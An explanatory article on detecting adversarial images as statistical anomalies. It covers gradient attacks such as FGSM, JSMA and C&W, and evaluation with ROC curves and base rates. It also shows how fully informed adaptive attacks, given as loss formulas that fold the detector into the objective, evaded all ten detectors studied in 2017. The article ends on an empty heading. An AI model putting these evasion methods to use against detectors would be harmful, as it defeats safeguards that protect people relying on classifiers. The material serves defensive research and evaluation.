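# Detecting adversarial images as statistical anomalies

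## Why would an adversarial image look anomalous?

An adversarial example is a natural input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. In an image, the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. For example, a photograph of a vehicle still looks like a vehicle, but the classifier labels it "ostrich". Detection is the attempt to identify and reject such images before anyone acts on the label. From 2016 on, many researchers built detectors on the assumption that adversarial images differ statistically from natural ones, even when they look ordinary to a person.

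### Classifiers, datasets and distortion

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values as a list of numbers and returns a probability for each possible class. It is usually a neural network, which is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and, in many networks, sets every negative result to zero (the ReLU operation). The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Their outputs, or activations, can serve as features, which describe the image more usefully than raw pixels do. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, so that the probabilities add up to one. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

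Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The gradient of the loss shows which way to adjust each weight. An attacker can hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient of the same loss with respect to the pixels, and use it to change the image. Most of the attacks below use some version of this method.

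Work on detection repeatedly uses two small datasets, whose sizes Carlini and Wagner (2017) give in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. MNIST holds 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, and a standard network labels 99.4% of them correctly. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images of ten kinds of object, each 32 by 32 pixels. It is harder to classify; the network that Carlini and Wagner used reached 91.5%, and the best of the time reached about 95%. If each pixel value is treated as a coordinate, an MNIST image is a point in a space of 784 dimensions, and a CIFAR-10 image, which has three colour values per pixel, is a point in a space of 3,072.

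Distortion is the size of the change to the natural image, and it is commonly measured in three ways. L0 counts the changed pixels, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel value. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses in advance which wrong label the classifier should give, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

### The early attacks

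In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, while keeping every pixel value within the valid range. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. Random noise reduced accuracy far less, even when it was much larger. On MNIST, changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 (on a pixel scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to 0%, but the classifier still got 51% right under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, which left the digits hardly readable.

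The examples also transferred, so images made on one network fooled others. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set in half, made adversarial examples on a network trained on one half, and enlarged the distortion to 0.1. A network with a different architecture, trained on the same half, misclassified 98% of them. A network trained on the other half misclassified 43%, compared with under 3% of images with random noise of the same size.

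Their search was slow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, needs a single gradient computation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here J is the loss for image x with true label y. Every pixel moves by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. An implementation then clips the result to the valid range of pixel values (*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, 2019). With ε at 0.25 on MNIST, one network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, at an average confidence of 97.6%.

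In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) replaced FGSM's single large step with many small ones. Their basic iterative method recomputes the gradient at each step and clips the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it produced finer changes than FGSM and fooled the classifier more often, at least up to moderate values of ε.

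The saliency-map attack (JSMA) changes few pixels but may change them a lot. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) computed how each output of the network responds to each pixel, then altered the pixels that most raised the target class's output while lowering the others. They repeated this until the label changed. On MNIST, the attack produced the chosen wrong digit 97% of the time and altered about 4% of the pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner's iterative C&W attack came later and was stronger than all of these attacks.

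### Pockets, linearity and tilted boundaries

A network can generalise well to new images even though nearly every one of those images has a misclassified neighbour. The explanations that researchers gave for this in the first three years rely on a common picture of image data. Almost every random setting of 784 pixels looks like static, so the settings that look like digits must occupy a tiny part of the space. Many researchers suppose that these settings lie near a surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold.

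Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy "pockets" of very low probability, scattered as densely as the rational numbers among the reals. A test set would then almost never contain a point from a pocket, even though almost every test image would have one nearby. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, turned the analogy into a classifier that labels numbers by their sign but reverses the label for rationals. A real number drawn at random is irrational with probability one, so the classifier's accuracy is perfect, yet every number has rationals arbitrarily close to it that get the wrong label. The analogy doesn't explain why a trained network would behave this way. Szegedy and colleagues offered it only as a possible explanation and admitted that they had no deep understanding of how often adversarial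 examples occur.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial images because they are too linear, rather than because they behave irregularly in small pockets of the input space. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum w·x of n pixel values. A change η to the image shifts the sum by w·η. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest increase comes from changing each one by exactly ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight, so for the same ε and m, the shift is greater in larger images. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, an average weight size of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per value, the shift is about 3. Random noise of the same size has little effect because its contributions to the sum mostly cancel.

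On this account, adversarial examples fill broad, contiguous regions, and the direction of the change matters more than its exact endpoint. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by moving an image increasing distances along the FGSM direction. Once ε was large enough, the label became wrong and stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. The account also better explains transfer, where an adversarial example made for one network fools another. Networks that approximate the same linear classifier would be vulnerable in the same directions, whereas scattered pockets would not be expected to match across networks. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both erred on an adversarial example, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

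In the same paper, Goodfellow and colleagues also fed an MNIST network 10,000 images of pure Gaussian noise, and for 98.35% of them it gave some digit a probability above one half. They concluded that these models behave sensibly only on a very thin manifold around the training data.

Tanay and Griffin found the dot-product argument unconvincing because w·x grows with the number of pixels just as the shift w·η does, so the ratio between them stays constant. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, trained a linear classifier on each version, and found the adversarial changes no less visible at the larger size. They also built two classes of image for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. In both classes, the left half of the image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. Moving an image across the boundary turns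 its right half from black through grey to white, at which point it really does belong to the other class. Linearity is therefore not sufficient to produce adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later reported that a network's output is markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones, which is a different problem for the linear explanation. FGSM still works, which is probably why that explanation stayed popular.

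Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that training data constrain a decision boundary only where there are data. In their picture, natural images are points on a flat sheet, with two classes side by side and the boundary cutting the sheet between them. The angle at which the boundary leans above and below the sheet doesn't affect accuracy. But if the boundary runs almost parallel to the sheet, a short step off the sheet from nearly any data point crosses it. They calculated the effect for a linear classifier on data with variance 1 along one direction and one millionth along another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes the label of only 0.2% of the data, but brings adversarial examples much closer to the data. In a high-dimensional space, a random step rarely heads straight for the boundary, which is consistent with noise being harmless. Tanay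 and Griffin saw the tilt as a form of overfitting. Their mathematics covers only linear classifiers, and they called the accompanying drawing a severe but useful oversimplification.

### The premise that detectors inherited

The three accounts differ on the shape and cause of adversarial regions, but they all place adversarial examples where natural data are rare. Designers of detectors needed only this shared claim.

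Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, reviewed all three and made the inference explicit. Moving along the data manifold can change what an image really shows, for instance from one digit to another. An adversarial change leaves the true class the same, so they reasoned that it must push the image off the manifold. They described this as an assumption. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, listed as known properties that adversarial regions have low probability, are contiguous, and lie off the data manifold but close to it. The list combines Szegedy's claim about low probability, Goodfellow's about contiguity, and Tanay and Griffin's about geometry as if they were one finding.

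*On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues, 2017) makes a stronger version of this argument, that adversarial examples must by definition differ statistically from legitimate data. If they followed the distribution that the classifier learned from its training data, the classifier would label them correctly. Because it mislabels them, they must follow a different distribution. This argument shows that adversarial examples are unusual as a set, but not that any one of them is improbable. If a classifier errs on 1% of natural images, an attacker could collect only those images and have a set with an unusual distribution but no improbable members. Grosse and colleagues also accepted that an adversarial example still belongs to the real distribution of its true class, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it lies off the manifold.

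Even if adversarial images lie outside the training distribution, harmless images may lie there too. *PixelDefend* (2017) found that adversarial examples fall outside the distribution, and its defence moves suspicious inputs back towards regions of higher density. In its tests, images with harmless random noise also fell outside the distribution. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, were more cautious, treating it as an open question whether adversarial changes are regular enough to detect and setting out to answer it by experiment.

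### Three places off the manifold

An image "off the manifold" can lie in quite different positions, and Feinman and colleagues distinguished three. Each class has its own part of the manifold. Suppose an attacker alters an image of a 3 so that the network labels it 7.

- The image may lie far from the natural 7s. It has left the 3s and crossed the boundary, but the region it landed in holds few images of either kind. A density score suits this case: measure how closely the training images labelled 7 crowd around the new image, and reject it if they are too sparse. Feinman and colleagues measured this in the features of the last hidden layer, where they expected each class to have a simpler shape than in pixel space.
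- It may lie near the natural 7s and also near the boundary between 3s and 7s. Density is then a poor guide, since plenty of 7s are close by. A measure of the network's uncertainty has a better chance, because small random variations of the network should disagree about a point so near the boundary.
- It may lie near the natural 7s but far from the boundary, for instance in a pocket of the kind that Szegedy and colleagues imagined, surrounded by real 7s. Feinman and colleagues expected serious difficulty here. Density may fail for the same reason as before. They hoped that uncertainty would help, since two points equally far from their nearest training data can still differ in how uncertain a model is about them, but nothing in the geometry promises a high value this far from the boundary.

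They therefore combined a density score with an uncertainty score. The attacker can partly control which case arises. For example, the basic iterative method can stop at the first wrong label, when the image is just across the boundary, or continue pushing the image deeper into the wrong class.

### Why detection looked like the easier task

Researchers first tried to build classifiers that label adversarial examples correctly. In adversarial training, the defender adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut the error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's remaining mistakes still had an average confidence of 81.4%. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first. Existing attacks succeeded against it less than 1% of the time, according to Feinman and colleagues,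 but the later C&W attack succeeded every time. In late 2017, Carlini and Wagner wrote that no defence had managed to classify adversarial examples correctly, and they gave this as the reason researchers had turned to detection.

A detector has less to do than a robust classifier, because it only has to recognize that something is wrong with an altered image, not that the image really shows a 3. It can then decline to answer. Metzen and colleagues had semi-autonomous systems in mind, where an alarm could switch off the automatic control and call a human. Their detector also left the classifier's weights unchanged, so the classifier lost no accuracy on the images that the detector let through. Adversarial training and distillation had both failed when attackers changed their methods. Grosse and colleagues thought a statistical difference that every adversarial example must have would end this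 arms race.

Metzen and colleagues pointed to one more advantage, which is secrecy. A system often has to show the classifier's predictions to its users, and therefore to attackers, but it can keep the detector's output private.

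## How is a detector tested against an attacker who knows of it?

Most detectors give each image a single score, which should be higher for more anomalous images, and reject the image if its score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that the detector rejects, and the false positive rate is the share of natural images that it wrongly rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. A detector that rejects every image has a perfect true positive rate but is useless, so judging a detector requires both rates.

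### ROC curves and AUC

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate as the threshold changes. Both rates are 0% when the detector rejects nothing and 100% when it rejects everything. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line between these two points. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random adversarial image scores as more anomalous than a random natural one, so an AUC of 50% is no better than chance and 100% is perfect separation.

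Detectors with the same AUC can differ greatly in practice. Suppose detector A gives half the adversarial images a higher score than any natural image, and scores the other half exactly as it scores natural images. Its AUC is 75%. Detector B ranks every adversarial image above three quarters of the natural images and below the remaining quarter, so its AUC is also 75%. If the operator can tolerate a false positive rate of 1%, A catches about half the adversarial images and B catches none. Carlini and Wagner asked researchers to report at least the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole curve. They also warned against reporting accuracy alone, because a detector with 60% accuracy may be very useful if it never rejects a natural image but useless if it rejects many.

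### When attacks are rare

Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high. Suppose that a system receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial, and that its detector has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector catches 80 adversarial images. It also rejects 1% of the 999,900 natural images, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Only 80 of the 10,079 alarms are real, or 0.8%. Bayes' theorem gives the general formula:

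P(adversarial | alarm) = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of all inputs that are adversarial, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Raising the TPR hardly helps, because even if the detector caught all 100 adversarial images, only about 1% of its alarms would be real. For half of the alarms to be real with the TPR at its original 80%, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.008%.

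Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that looks for intruders on computer systems. His example was a small installation that writes 1,000,000 audit records a day, with two intrusions affecting 20 of them. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, even software that detected every intrusion could raise a false alarm on only about one record in 100,000. Axelsson expected that an operator who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm.

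How serious this is for image classifiers depends on the base rate, which attackers can raise by sending more adversarial images. If one image in ten were adversarial, about 90% of the alarms from the detector in the first example would be real, but the detector would still reject one natural image in a hundred.

### Three attackers

The true positive rate also depends on who made the adversarial images and what they knew. In their 2017 study, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from the first seven papers on the subject. Three used a second neural network, and three used principal component analysis, which describes data by the directions in which they vary most. Two used other statistical tests, and two blurred the image or added randomness to the network. Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild seven of the detectors before attacking them because the designers had not released their code.

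They considered three attackers. The oblivious attacker doesn't know there is a detector and attacks only the classifier. The fully informed attacker knows how the detector works and has all its parameters. The partly informed attacker knows the kind of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data.

A partly informed attacker can train a substitute in the same way as the real system but on other data, attack the substitute with full access to it, and rely on transfer to fool the real system. To simulate this, Carlini and Wagner split the training set between the attacker and the defender, giving half to each. They considered this test worth running only if the oblivious attack had failed and the fully informed one had succeeded. If the oblivious attack works, an attacker who knows more can repeat it, and if the attack with full access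 fails, one with partial knowledge will fail too.

In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) considered it unreasonable to assume that a defence can stay secret, whereas Metzen and colleagues had counted the detector's secrecy as an advantage. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues followed Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 1883 that cryptography relies on, which holds that a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret, like a cipher key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers newly drawn for each input can meet this standard, but a fixed random vector added to every output can't, because an attacker can recover it by comparing the observed output with the expected one. A detector's parameters also make a poor secret if the attacker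 can do nearly as well with a substitute trained on other data.

### Measuring robustness by distortion

An attacker can always succeed if there is no limit on distortion, for example by turning a 3 into a real 7. Carlini and Wagner therefore measured the mean L2 distance between natural images and the adversarial examples their attack found for them. By this measure, a detector is useful if it forces the attacker to change images more than the unprotected classifier would.

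On MNIST, the mean distance for the unprotected classifier was 2.05. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.07. Carlini and colleagues noted that the median distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9, so no defence could require much more than that. On CIFAR-10, the unprotected distance was only 0.169, equivalent to changing every colour value by about 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual 0 to 255 scale. A detector can therefore multiply the distortion required on CIFAR-10 several times and still leave it invisible.

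### The C&W attack

All three attackers used versions of the method that Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, had developed to find the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. It starts from the natural image x and adjusts the altered image x′ by gradient descent, a long series of small steps, to minimise

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 distortion. The second is low when the classifier gives the label t that the attacker wants:

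ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, and the inner maximum is the largest logit of any class other than t. Suppose that the image shows a 3, the target is 7, and the two logits are 9 and 4. The difference is 5, and gradient descent can reduce it by lowering the logit for 3 or raising the one for 7. The difference becomes negative once the logit for 7 is larger. The outer maximum stops the loss from falling below −κ, so once the logit for 7 exceeds every other logit by κ, the search only reduces the distortion. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes the equivalent loss used in the software library of the same name, which is zero exactly when the target's logit exceeds every other by at least κ.

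The confidence margin κ controls how far past the decision boundary the image is. At κ = 0 it is only just misclassified. A larger κ produces a high-confidence adversarial example, which requires more distortion but transfers better. When Carlini and Wagner trained two networks on different halves of MNIST, the share of examples that transferred rose steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. A partly informed attacker can therefore raise κ when the first attempts don't transfer.

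The constant c sets how much changing the label counts relative to limiting the distortion. If c is too small, the attack minimizes its objective by leaving the image almost unchanged and correctly labelled. If c is too large, the first steps move towards the wrong label regardless of how much they distort the image. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but produced larger distortions. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to look for the smallest c that worked, lowering c after each success and raising it after each failure. In their comparison of loss functions, they tried 20 values of c per image, with 10,000 steps of gradient descent for each.

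They also had to keep the result a valid image. They wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and used gradient descent to adjust w. They then rounded every pixel to one of the 256 levels an image file can store and checked that the attack still worked.

### Why the loss uses logits

A similar loss could use the softmax probabilities, but its gradient varies too much for one value of c to work throughout the search. When the classifier is nearly certain that an image shows a 3, the probability of a 7 is close to zero, and small changes to the image barely affect it. Carlini and Wagner found that the average gradient of one such loss was about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, around the natural image, and about one half at the closest adversarial example. The search can't leave the natural image unless c is larger than the inverse of the gradient, or about a million. Near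 the adversarial example, a c of about 2 would be enough, and a c of a million would make the distortion term negligible. Logits change almost linearly between the two images, so a loss that uses them can keep the same c throughout.

In a test on MNIST with randomly chosen target classes, an attack using the loss above with κ = 0 found an adversarial example every time. When the same formula used probabilities in place of logits, the attack found one only 44% of the time.

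This also explains why defensive distillation had looked so strong. It trains the network with a softmax that divides the logits by a constant, then removes the division when the network is used. With a constant of 100, the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. This pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient was usually rounded to zero, so older attacks could not use it to find adversarial images.

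### Adding the detector to the attack

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. To beat a detector, the attacker needs an image that the classifier assigns to the target class t and the detector accepts. Carlini and Wagner built both requirements into the attack's objective in two ways.

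One is to treat "adversarial" as an extra class. Some detectors already work like this. Their designers train the classifier itself to recognise N ordinary classes and an additional class, N + 1, for adversarial images. The C&W attack then needs no alteration, because the target class can win only by beating the adversarial class along with all the others. When the detector is a separate network, the attacker can combine it with the classifier into one function G:

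G(x)ᵢ = Z(x)ᵢ for i ≤ N

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z(x)ⱼ, where n = N

D(x) is the detector's logit, positive when it rejects the image. If the classifier's largest logit is 10 and D(x) is 0.3, the extra class gets 13 and becomes the predicted label. If D(x) is −0.3, the extra class gets 7 and the classifier's ordinary label is kept. This works as long as the largest logit is positive. The attacker replaces Z with G in the C&W loss and searches for an image that G labels t.

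The other way is to add a penalty. If s(x) is the anomaly score and τ the level that the attacker wants to stay below, the objective becomes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)), with ℓ₂(x′) = max(s(x′) − τ, 0)

The penalty is zero once the score is low enough. Carlini and Wagner used this form against a detector that rejects images in sparse regions of feature space. Their score was the negative logarithm of the density. They set τ to the median score of the training images, so a successful adversarial example had to look more typical than half of them. They first fooled the classifier alone and then started from that image to get past the detector, because the two tasks may need different values of c.

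### How a bad loss flatters the detector

Probabilities cause the same difficulty when a detector's score enters the objective. One of the ten detectors runs the classifier many times with random changes and rejects an image if the predictions vary. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it through an extra class, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial images. Its score came from probabilities, so gradient descent could not make useful progress for any constant c. They then replaced the loss with the sum of the ordinary logit losses over many fixed versions of the randomised network, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time against the same detector. If they had stopped at the first attack, they could have reported the detector as a partly successful defence.

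Other defences contain steps that have no useful gradient, such as rounding. An attacker can replace the gradient of such a step with an approximation. For example, if a filter returns nearly the same image it receives, Carlini and colleagues suggest running the filter normally but computing the gradient as if the filter left the image unchanged. Against a random component, they suggest repeating each step of the attack with different random draws to estimate the gradient reliably. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks on thirteen defences, which usually involved writing a better loss, choosing a way to minimise it, and revising both after each attempt. Because there is no standard adaptive attack that a designer can simply run, the strength of a claim that a detector survived one depends on how much effort went into the attack.

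### Results of the 2017 study

Six of the ten detectors were significantly less effective than their designers had believed, even against the oblivious attacker, who used the C&W attack and did not try to avoid detection. The fully informed attacker got past all ten. Five detectors did not increase robustness, three increased it slightly, and two increased it only on simple data. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner could defeat every detector with changes too small to see.

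This tally omits differences between the detectors. The randomised detector forced the attackers to use about five times as much distortion on CIFAR-10, and they called it the only one of the ten that was not completely broken. The changes were still invisible because the starting distortion was so small. Whether the detector failed depends on whether it is judged by the relative increase in distortion or by what a person would notice.

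The study used only MNIST and CIFAR-10, although the designers of one detector had tested theirs on ImageNet. Carlini and Wagner pointed to earlier work in which ImageNet classifiers were even easier to attack. An attack can prove that an adversarial example exists within a certain distance, but its failure doesn't prove that there is none. Their distortion figures are therefore upper limits on the robustness of the detectors they built, which a better attack could lower.

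Most of the papers they examined had followed none of the practices that they went on to recommend:

- Test with strong iterative attacks. FGSM and JSMA are acceptable as a first check, but most of the detectors that caught them failed against stronger attacks.
- Show that a fully informed attacker fails, by applying a strong attack to a function that is lowest when the image fools both classifier and detector.
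- Use more than MNIST, where several detectors performed far better than on CIFAR-10.
- Release the source code.

### What later guidance added

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a longer set of instructions in 2019. They advise designers to begin with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, no experiment could refute the claim that the defence works. Critics must also stay within the threat model. If a designer claims robustness to L2 distortions up to 1.5, an adversarial example with an L2 distortion above 1.5 doesn't break the defence, even if its L-infinity distortion is small, though it may be informative.

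They saw no justification for studying the oblivious attacker as a threat model. The 2017 study had included that attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it. Carlini and Wagner now regretted not saying so explicitly, and discouraged others from citing the study to justify tests against such an attacker.

Much of the guidance explains how to recognise an attack that has failed for technical reasons. Many small steps should work better than a single large one, and doubling their number should make no further difference. Allowing more distortion should never lower the success rate, which must eventually reach 100%. At an L-infinity distortion of 0.5, for instance, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey, so if a defence still appears to beat random guessing, something is wrong with the test. An attacker with full access should also do better than one without.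 If an attack that uses no gradients beats one that does, the defence has probably hidden the gradient without removing the adversarial examples.

The 2019 guidance also recommends trying every attack on each image and counting the image as defended only if all of them fail. Separate results for each attack may show that one defence is better against attack X and another against attack Y, which is of little use when an attacker can choose either.

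Carlini and colleagues described their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient, since a worthless defence could satisfy every item. They wanted independent researchers to re-test defences even when the designers had followed all the advice. They estimated that only one paper set out to re-test defences for every ten that proposed them, although a single paper can cover many defences, as the 2017 study did.

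## Can a second network learn to recognise adversarial images?

The most direct way to build a detector is to generate many adversarial images and train a network to tell them from natural ones. The designer doesn't need to know how the two sets differ, because the network learns this in training. Three groups tried this in early 2017. Grosse and colleagues gave the classifier an extra class for adversarial images. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017), in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*, trained a separate classifier on the pixels. Metzen and colleagues attached a small network to one of the classifier's hidden layers.

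### An extra class for adversarial images

Grosse and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier and attacked every image in its training set. They then trained a new network on the natural images with their usual labels and the adversarial images with the label "outlier". Each training batch was two thirds natural and one third adversarial. To test the new network, they attacked it directly with FGSM and JSMA, starting from images it had not seen. An attack failed if the network gave the altered image either its correct label or the label "outlier".

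On MNIST, the network detected 99.8% of FGSM images at ε = 0.2 and a larger share at higher ε. It detected 83.8% of JSMA images and mislabelled nearly all the rest. The extra class lowered accuracy on natural images from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the network classified about 0.5% of natural images as outliers.

The method worked less well on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps that the classifier checks for malware. JSMA still succeeded, although it had to change an average of 5.8 features per app instead of 2.3. Grosse and colleagues counted this as making the attack harder.

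They also tested whether the detector could recognise an attack it had not been trained on. A network trained on JSMA images detected 96.6% of FGSM images at ε = 0.275 and 77% at ε = 0.1, but a network trained on FGSM images detected under 10% of JSMA images. When they made the JSMA images on a substitute network without the extra class, the real network detected 97% of them, a higher share than when they attacked it directly. They took this as evidence that the detector could withstand an attacker who adapts. In a footnote, they concede that attacks based on optimisation, such as C&W, get past it, but add that these need more computation.

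### A separate classifier on the pixels

Gong and colleagues left the original classifier unchanged and trained a second network to label each image as natural or adversarial. Against the gradient sign attacks, its accuracy was about 99% or higher on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

They then attacked the detector with the same gradient sign methods. When they altered the adversarial images a second time, the detector still rejected all of them, and they concluded that it was robust. It also rejected nearly all the natural images they altered in this way. Gong and colleagues did not consider this a problem, because their aim was to block adversarial images. But it meant that a small change could reverse the detector's output, at least for natural images. The attack may have failed on adversarial images because a gradient sign step adds more of the noise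 that the detector had learned to recognise. To get past the detector, an attacker needs to search for an image without that noise.

Gong and colleagues reported a different weakness. They trained a detector on CIFAR-10 images that FGSM had altered with ε = 0.03, then tested it at several values of ε. The detector caught at least 99.9% of the images at 0.03, 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.3% at 0.01. Their detectors generally caught either almost all adversarial images or almost none.

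A detector trained on FGSM images also failed on JSMA images, and vice versa, whereas Grosse and colleagues had found that training on JSMA helped against FGSM. A detector trained on both attacks caught over 99% of each. Gong and colleagues compared the two kinds of adversarial image to unrelated datasets such as CIFAR-10 and SVHN, since a network can learn both but learning one doesn't prepare it for the other.

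### A detector on a hidden layer

Metzen and colleagues gave their detector the classifier's features instead of the pixels. Their classifier for CIFAR-10 was a 32-layer ResNet, a deep network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. They trained it as usual, fixed its weights, and made one adversarial version of each training image. They then trained a small network, attached to one of the classifier's hidden layers, to output the probability that an image was adversarial.

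They tested the detector against FGSM, the basic iterative method and DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. The test sets held equal numbers of natural and adversarial images, so random guessing would be right half the time. The detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time when the attack cut it below 10%. People could not see the changes in any of these images.

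The best layer for the detector depended on the attack. For FGSM and the iterative method, it was a middle layer, where the network had already extracted some abstract features but still kept the image's full spatial resolution. For DeepFool, a later layer was better.

On images from ten ImageNet classes, the detector's accuracy was at least 85% except against the weakest version of the L2 iterative attack, where it did no better than chance. A detector trained on a stronger version of the same attack was right 78% of the time on those images. They therefore did contain something a network could recognise, although the first detector had not learned to recognise it by training on them directly.

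Detectors trained on small changes generally worked on larger ones, but not the reverse. On CIFAR-10, training on the iterative method also prepared the detector for FGSM, but not vice versa. Metzen and colleagues concluded that detectors generalise best to attacks similar to or weaker than the one they were trained on. This limits their value as a defence, since attackers will look for stronger attacks.

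### Training against an attacker who adapts

Metzen and colleagues also tested an attacker with full access to the detector. At each step of the basic iterative method, this attacker mixes two directions:

x ← Clip( x + α · [ (1 − σ) · sign(∇ₓ J_cls) + σ · sign(∇ₓ J_det) ] )

J_cls is the classifier's loss for the correct label, and J_det is the detector's loss for the label "adversarial". Raising J_cls makes the classifier err, and raising J_det makes the detector accept the image. The number σ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two losses, α is the step size, and Clip keeps every pixel within the allowed distance of its original value. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than chance, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%.

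They responded by training the detector on this attack. They made new adversarial images for every batch, rather than in advance, using the detector's current weights and a random σ, so the attack kept adapting to the detector as it trained. After this dynamic training, the detector was right more than 70% of the time for every σ.

That is well above chance, but up to three answers in ten are still wrong. The test was also narrow, because the attacker could change each colour value by at most one step on the 0 to 255 scale and used the same iterative method as in training.

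### The re-evaluation

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt all three detectors and confirmed that they caught nearly all FGSM and JSMA images. The first two could also learn to recognise C&W images from MNIST when the attacker was unaware of the detector. After training on C&W images, the network with an extra class caught 98.5% of new ones, and the separate classifier caught 98%. The detectors even recognised targeted attacks after training only on untargeted ones.

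On CIFAR-10, the same detectors had to reject 40% of natural images to catch 70% of adversarial ones. Carlini and Wagner noted that neither paper had claimed robustness on CIFAR-10, although Gong and colleagues had reported about 99% accuracy on that dataset against the gradient sign attacks.

Adaptive attacks that combined the classifier and the detector in one objective succeeded every time. On MNIST, the mean L2 distortion rose from 2.05 without a detector to 2.26 with the extra class and 2.31 with the separate classifier. On CIFAR-10, it rose by less than 5%.

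The attacker didn't need the detector's parameters. When Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker and the defender half of the MNIST training set each, 98% of the images transferred between undefended networks, at a mean distortion of 5.1, and 98% still transferred when both networks had the extra class, at a mean distortion of 5.3. The results for the separate classifier were the same.

Metzen and colleagues' detector had trouble even with the oblivious attack. Carlini and Wagner found it hard to train and tried several optimisers, settings and starting weights. On CIFAR-10, their best version caught 81% of C&W images, compared with 99% of FGSM and JSMA images, and rejected 28% of natural images. The adaptive attack evaded it completely and raised the mean distortion by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227. That increase was the largest of the three, but a distortion of 0.227 is still equivalent to changing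 every colour value by only about one step out of 255.

In Carlini and Wagner's transfer test on MNIST, the attacker had access to the classifier but not the detector. Examples that were only just misclassified got past the detector 84% of the time. Those misclassified with high confidence got past it 98% of the time, but they needed 28% more distortion. Carlini and Wagner describe training this detector on a fixed set of adversarial images, so these results don't cover the version with dynamic training.

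### Traces of known attacks

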